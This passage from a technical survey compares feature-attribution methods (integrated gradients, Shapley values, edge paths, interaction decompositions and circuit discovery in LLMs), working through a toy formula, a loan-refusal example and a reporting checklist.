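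*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) therefore proposes replacing EAP-IG's score with conductance. It proves that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, while EAP-IG may not. For example, a branch that computes a² from a = x² adds 1 to the output as x goes from 0 to 1, but EAP-IG scores it 2/3, which ranks it below a branch that adds 0.8x. In tests on four models, conductance found circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts were resampled, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

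How much do these choices change the circuit in practice? Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied them one or two at a time in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. The task was to complete a range of years with a later year. Their reported sizes and overlaps are enough to work out how many connections each circuit shares with the 28-connection circuit in the first row:

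| Path | Replacement | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mean | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Input | Altered prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Input | Mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 41% |
| Activations | Altered prompt | 17 | 4 | 20% |

Changing the replacement from the mean to the altered prompt gave a smaller circuit contained in the first one. Changing the path had a larger effect. The second and fourth circuits use the same replacement and are equally accurate, but they share at most 4 connections.

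Circuits can also differ when the method stays the same. When Méloux and colleagues only resampled the prompts, pairs of circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Their other two tasks are weaker evidence about the choice of path, because the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the path to the model, bending it to avoid stretches where the slopes are close to zero. With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's connections removed, the circuit it found recovered 80.1% of the model's performance on name completion, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG. On the year task, the figures were 99.8% and 97.6%. EAP-GP took almost five times as long. Its formula multiplies the average slope along the bent path by the straight-line change in the activation, so completeness fails for the same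 reason as in EAP-IG over the input.

### Should IG be used between layers?

IG can also divide the value of a feature in one layer among the features of an earlier layer. The main argument for using it there is that the axes used to describe a layer's activations are often arbitrary. Suppose we rotate them so that one axis points from the baseline straight to the activations. The baseline and the activations then have the same coordinates along all the other axes, so those axes should get no credit. Among averages over monotone paths, only the straight line guarantees this for every model.

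Another path fails in the running example. Suppose one new axis measures the sum of the two activations and the other measures their difference. The difference is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). But along the edge path that moves a₁ first, the difference rises and then falls back to 0, and it gets 4/3 out of the total of 7.

Baseline Shapley also gives the difference zero credit if we recompute it along the new axes, but it then runs the model on different mixtures of activations. We can exclude Baseline Shapley only by requiring the same path for every choice of axes. That requirement is reasonable where the axes are arbitrary, but it is less convincing for neurons, whose axes are special because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

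Critics doubt that slopes near a baseline of zero or the mean reveal much about the model's actual activations. They also see no need for completeness and doubt that any sensible method can provide it. Defenders reply that without a fixed total, nothing limits the size of an attribution. This reply is persuasive if the goal is to divide a total into shares, but the goal here is often just to find which features interact strongly. Defenders themselves give up completeness when they combine attributions across many texts, because they take the root mean square, so attributions of 3 and −3 give 3 instead of cancelling.

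The baseline is also unsettled. If an activation is 0 or 2 equally often and the next layer squares it, the mean activation is 1, which gives an output of 1, but the mean output is 2. Using the mean as the baseline in every layer therefore gives totals that differ between layers.

A more practical reason to use IG is that it can take less computation to cover all pairs of features between two layers, because one gradient calculation gives the slopes for every earlier feature at once. For a single pair, though, removing the earlier feature takes only one run, while IG takes many gradient calculations.

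### Rankings instead of shares

A full causal account of n interacting parts takes 2ⁿ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution*. This is manageable for a few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, uses exact Shapley values to divide a head's importance among its three input channels, which needs only eight combinations of clean and altered channels. Methods for whole models usually produce only a ranking or a selection of parts.

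ACDC, an older search method, removes connections one at a time and keeps a connection only if removing it changes the output enough. Earlier removals stay in place during each test. With two OR connections, ACDC drops the first one it tests and then keeps the second, so the testing order determines which one appears in the circuit. ACDC can still find small circuits that work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in four models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to match the full model's behaviour.

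Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking by training. Each step picks a random number of parts to keep, blends the others towards their altered activations, and adjusts every part's score to preserve the clean answer. After one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of IG, shifted to average zero, but further training moves them away from IG. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores do not divide a total among the parts. Matryoshka attribution and weaker gradient methods largely agreed about attention heads, and their rankings differed mainly in where they placed MLP blocks.

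The method leads the *MIB* leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matches the full model would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts favour the clean answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because the selection leaves out parts that work against that answer. On a second measure, which gives better scores to small circuits that still give the right answer, IG did slightly better for some types of part.

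## How should one choose a method and report the result?

The choice between complete methods matters only if it could change the conclusion someone wants to draw. One can check this by switching the features in different orders from their baseline values to their values in the input being explained, and recording how much each feature's credit varies.

In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the features can change in two orders. If x₁ changes first, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 5, whereas they get 6 and 1 if x₂ changes first. The ranking therefore depends on the order. But both features get a positive amount in either order, so an analyst can report that both raised the output without choosing a sharing rule.

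### Measuring the range over orders

Bank analysts often explain why a forecast of credit losses differs from the previous one by updating the inputs in a single order. Mei and Lin (2026) describe this procedure in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. The analysts replace one input at a time, such as the loan portfolio or the economic scenario, rerun the forecast, and attribute the resulting change to that input. This is an edge path, so the amounts add up exactly to the difference between the forecasts but depend on the order.

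Different orders pass through the same coalitions, so covering every order requires only one run per coalition. With k inputs and both forecasts already computed, Mei and Lin count 2ᵏ − 2 further runs, or 30 for five inputs. If there are too many inputs for that, one can sample orders at random. Mei and Lin suggest pairing each sampled order with its reverse and reporting a standard error.

A standard error cannot replace the range, because it measures only how well the sample estimates the average. In the running example, every order gives x₁ either 2 or 6. With 400 sampled orders, the average would be close to 4, with a standard error of about 0.1. More sampling would reduce the standard error but not the range.

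Testing a feature only in the first and last positions can also mislead. In x₁x₂(1 − x₃), with all features going from 0 to 1, x₁ adds nothing when it moves first or last, but it adds 1 when it moves after x₂ and before x₃. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) reports a similar pattern for capital gains in census data on income. Capital gains contributed least when they came after marital status and before capital losses, and most when they came after capital losses and before marital status. Placing them before both or after both gave values in between.

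The range of credits across orders covers edge paths and their averages, but not necessarily other paths. With two features, it covers every monotone path if the mixed partial derivative f₁₂ keeps one sign throughout the rectangle. The interaction credit of x₁ is the integral of f₁₂ over the area below the path. If f₁₂ is never negative, this integral rises or stays level as the area grows, from zero to the whole interaction term. In the running example f₁₂ is 8x₂, so the range from 2 to 6 covers IG too. IG can fall outside the range when f₁₂ changes sign, as in x₁x₂(x₂ − 1), so IG is worth computing as well whenever the model has usable slopes.

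With more features, the guarantee holds for a feature if each of its mixed partial derivatives keeps one sign. Its slope is then highest at one combination of endpoints for the other features and lowest at another, and for each combination there is an order of changing the features that reaches it.

If the ranges of two features do not overlap, every average over orders ranks them the same way, so the analyst can rank them without choosing a particular average. But a range applies to only one baseline and one definition of absence. From the baseline (0.5, 0.5), the ranges in the running example are 1.5 to 3 and 2 to 3.5, which are narrower but still overlap.

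### Four questions that narrow the choice

| Question | Answer | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| What is the point of comparison? | One particular case | That case as the baseline |
| | The usual output | An average over data |
| What does absence mean? | The program receives another value | Baseline or marginal values |
| | Nobody knows the value | Conditional values |
| | Someone changes the feature in the world | Causal values |
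| Do values in between make sense? | Yes, on a scale one can defend | The straight line |
| | No | Edge paths |
| Do the features change in a real order? | Yes | Only the orders that respect it |
| | No | All orders equally |

The comparison comes first because it sets the total and the size of the interaction.

The next question is what it means for an input to be absent, because the answer can make the third question unnecessary. Conditional values are defined only for whole coalitions, so anyone who needs them cannot use a straight-line path. Baseline and marginal values require running the model on mixed inputs, and Mei and Lin note that some mixtures are impossible. For example, a new version of a forecasting model may need data in a format that last year's loan file lacks. Mei and Lin recommend treating two such inputs as one player. The pair then receives a single share, so the interaction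 between them no longer has to be divided. The report should state that they were combined, because that interaction may be large.

The answer to the third question determines whether to use the straight line or the edge paths. Economic variables such as unemployment can take every value between last year's and this year's, but there is nothing meaningful between two loan files with different borrowers or two versions of a program. Mei and Lin add that models often sort balances into brackets, which makes the slopes zero almost everywhere even though a balance is continuous. For systems with both kinds of input, they suggest combining gradients for the continuous inputs with Shapley values for the rest. They offer all this as guidance and do not test it on an actual forecast.

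The straight line is a reasonable default when intermediate values make sense but there is no reason to prefer a particular path. If the scale of a feature is only a convention, ordinary edge paths are safer because they give the same attributions on every scale.

A real order of change can override both. If one input had to change before another could, averaging in the reverse order gives weight to a sequence that could not have happened. An order that is only assumed needs more caution. *Paris as a 15-Minute City* (2026), a travel study, compared ordinary Shapley values with values under assumed orders. The number of cars a person owned received more credit when it came early, while the credit for owning a bicycle barely changed. The study interprets these shifts as sensitivity to the assumed order, not as causal effects. Rerunning the attribution under each plausible order, as the study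 did, shows which results depend on the assumption.

A path method can also use causal knowledge. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diagram of which features cause which and trains a model to predict each feature from its direct causes. It then splits each feature's credit between the feature and its causes. The causes receive credit according to how much of the feature's change they predict, and the feature keeps the rest.

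Suppose that x₁ causes x₂ in the running example and accounts for half of its rise. IG gives 3.33 to x₁ and 3.67 to x₂. The causal version passes half of the 3.67 to x₁, so the attributions become 5.17 and 1.83. They still add up to 7, but x₁'s attribution now includes its indirect effect through x₂. The calculation still uses points on the straight line, so the line divides the interaction before the causal diagram redirects any credit.

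The basic formula passes credit back only one causal step. If A causes B, B causes C, and the model uses only C, then B gets some credit and A gets none. Michiels and colleagues extend the formula to longer chains. Like causal Shapley values, both versions can violate the dummy axiom.

In the synthetic test, the method's rankings were the closest to the true effects of changing each feature, and it took minutes while causal Shapley values took hours. However, the test used the true causal mechanisms, which real users do not have. The method also did better than IG at finding the genes that drive a cell's response to interferon, using only an approximate diagram. That result is more relevant to practice, although finding causes in a cell is a different goal from explaining what a program did.

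### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applications with the formula of the running example. Feature x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a checking account, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan. Each feature is otherwise 0. The lender refuses an applicant who has neither and so scores 0, and approves one who has both and so scores 7.

With the approved applicant as the baseline, the missing account lowers the score by 2 to 6 points and the missing loan record lowers it by 1 to 5. In the United States, lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. According to the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, the rules don't set a number of reasons, but listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that lists both reasons therefore doesn't need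 to choose a sharing rule, because both lower the score in every order. The sharing rule matters if the lender wants to say which reason weighed more, or if there are more candidate reasons than places on the notice.

To rank the two, the lender can go through the questions in turn.

The applicant wants to know why others were successful, so an approved application is a suitable baseline and the total is −7.

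The reasons in the notice must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. Conditional values could credit a factor that the model never uses, so they are a poor basis for the notice. The lender should use baseline values, which come from running the model with individual columns replaced.

Both columns are yes-or-no, with no values in between. Since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, the lender could replace 4x₁x₂² with 4x₁x₂ without changing any possible application's score. But the IG attributions would change from −3.33 and −3.67 to −4 and −3, which would switch the main reason. Attributions along edge paths would stay the same.

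The remaining choice is the order in which the features change. If people can get a loan without having a checking account, nothing favours one order, and equal weights give −4 for the account and −3 for the loan record. If every loan in the lender's records required an account, nobody can have a repaid loan and no account. The only path through real applications then passes through a person with an account and no repaid loan, who scores 2. This path assigns −5 to having no repaid loan and −2 to having no account. The ranking therefore depends on whether loans require an account, which nobody can learn from the model.

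### Leaving the interaction undivided

Instead of answering these questions, one can report the interaction separately. In the running example, one would report 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 4 for their interaction. This loses no information and needs no rule for dividing the interaction, but it still needs a baseline and a definition of absence.

Several methods produce such lists, usually for single features and pairs, but not all of them separate main effects from interactions. Baniecki and colleagues compare the methods on x₁ + x₁x₂² with a zero baseline. At (1, 1) the output is 2 higher than at the baseline, with 1 coming from the main effect of x₁ and 1 from the interaction. Feature x₂ has no main effect, because changing it alone from the baseline doesn't change the output.

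| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction | Leak into main effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Sum of powers | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Meta-attributions from Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.5 in x₁, 0.5 in x₂ | No |
| Meta-attributions from IG | 1 | 0 | 0.33 in x₁, 0.67 in x₂ | No |

Integrated Hessians applies IG twice. The first pass gives x₂ two thirds of the interaction. The second pass applies IG to that attribution and again gives x₂ two thirds, so 4/9 of the interaction is counted as an effect of x₂ alone. In the running example, this reverses the ranking of the main effects. They are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but integrated Hessians returns 2.44 and 2.78, with only 1.78 left as interaction.

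Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix the method by assigning main effects and pair terms directly and using the double integral only for larger groups. Standard ReLU networks cause another problem because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula misses interactions that lie on the boundaries between pieces.

Meta-attributions, which Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2026, break down an existing attribution into parts. To measure how x₂ affects the attribution of x₁, one holds x₁ at its explained value and compares its attribution with x₂ absent and with x₂ present. IG gives x₁ an attribution of 1 without x₂ and 1.33 with it, so the interaction contributes 0.33. With more features, one averages the difference over coalitions as in the Shapley value. The parts always add up to the original attribution.

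A meta-attribution has a direction, from one feature to the attribution of another, but this direction comes from the method and does not reveal a cause. IG's split of one third and two thirds reappears in the last row of the table, so meta-attributions show how much of each share is interaction but do not help justify that share. They also do not make an incomplete method complete. Applied to gradient times input, they give interaction amounts of 1 and 2, which add up to three times the true interaction.

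Baniecki and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They put four pictures in a grid, named all four objects in the text, and measured how much of the interaction linked each word to the right picture. A standard attribution method could only score 0.25, the chance level, because it rates words and image patches separately and has no way to link them. Its meta-attribution version scored 0.84. A fairer comparison is with two existing interaction methods, which scored 0.79 and 0.86 but took much longer to run.

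### What happens to larger groups?

Reporting interactions separately, instead of dividing them among the features, makes the list of results longer. A model with 14 features has 14 main effects and 91 pairwise interactions. Adding groups of three brings the list to 469 numbers, and including groups of every size brings it to 16,383. Most users will stop at pairs, but *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that n-Shapley values, one family of methods, reach the exact decomposition only when they include groups of every size.

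A complete list that stops at pairs has to put the larger terms somewhere, which brings back the sharing problem. The product x₁x₂x₃, with all features going from 0 to 1, has one interaction of 1 among all three. The published formulas for pairwise lists give:

| Method | Each main effect | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sum of powers | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 |
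| Integrated Hessians, repaired | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Every row adds up to 1, although no single feature or pair changes the output on its own. Faith-Shap finds the main effects and pair terms that best fit the coalition values as a whole, so it can return a negative main effect here. Shapley-Taylor always divides a larger term equally among its pairs. Sum of powers accounts for exponents, so for x₁x₂x₃² it gives 1/4 to the pair of x₁ and x₂ and 3/8 to each of the other two pairs.

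Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest Shapley-Taylor or sum of powers for finding strong interactions of one particular size, and the repaired integrated Hessians for studying all sizes up to a limit. A report can more simply list the main effects and the few largest exact interaction terms, then give the sum of everything else as a remainder. The list stays complete and short, and no pair gets credit for an effect that depends on a third feature. Large positive and negative terms can cancel in the remainder, so the report should also give the sum of their absolute values.

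### What belongs in the report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, but do not present it as an agreed standard. Five of the items determine how much interaction there is and how it is divided among the features.

A report of attributions should state the exact output being explained (a probability or its log-odds, for example), the definition of a feature, the baseline, the coalition value, and the path or set of coalitions. It should also cover the axioms, the accuracy of the computation, and the evidence that the attributions describe the model.

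Sarpong and Commey also give a procedure for comparing two methods that disagree. The steps are to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their baselines and coalition values, and then measure the approximation error of each. The disagreement is substantive only if all of this matches. IG and Baseline Shapley pass every check in the running example, so their different rankings come from the path.

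Their sample report on a credit-risk model shows that the checklist leaves out how much of the prediction is interaction and whether another sharing rule would change the ranking. The report describes a tree ensemble with 14 columns and Shapley values relative to 1,000 reference rows, and it warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, but it covers neither of those points. Its statement that there is no sampling error is true of the calculation for those 1,000 rows, but if they are a sample from a larger training set, another sample would give somewhat different attributions.

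Two extra lines would fill the gap, one for the size of the interactions and one for the range over orders. With these additions, a report on the running example could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂², which is 7 at (1, 1) |
| 2. Features and display | Two separate columns, signed amounts |
| 3. Baseline | (0, 0), with output 0, so the total is 7 |
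| 4. Coalition value | Absent features take their baseline values |
| 5. Path or coalitions | Both orders with equal weight (Baseline Shapley) |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry hold, proportionality does not |
| 7. Approximation | None, four runs of the model |
| 8. Sanity check | Not needed for a known formula |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | The baseline (0.5, 0.5) gives 2.25 and 2.75 |
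| 10. Known failure modes | The ranking depends on the baseline and the sharing rule |
| Added: interaction | Main effects 2 and 1, interaction 4 |
| Added: range over orders | x₁ from 2 to 6, x₂ from 1 to 5 |
| Attributions | x₁ 4, x₂ 3 |

For a trained network, the eighth item would state whether the attributions change when random weights replace the learned ones. If they barely change, they give little information about what the network has learned. The ninth would usually include a deletion or insertion score and the replacement value used. Such scores are highly sensitive to that value, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues.

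A few sentences are enough for a reader who doesn't want the table. Compared with (0, 0), both features raised the output. Of the total increase of 7, x₁ alone accounts for 2, x₂ alone for 1, and the remaining 4 required both. Splitting that 4 equally ranks x₁ slightly above x₂, but other defensible rules rank x₂ higher, so no decision should depend on the ranking.
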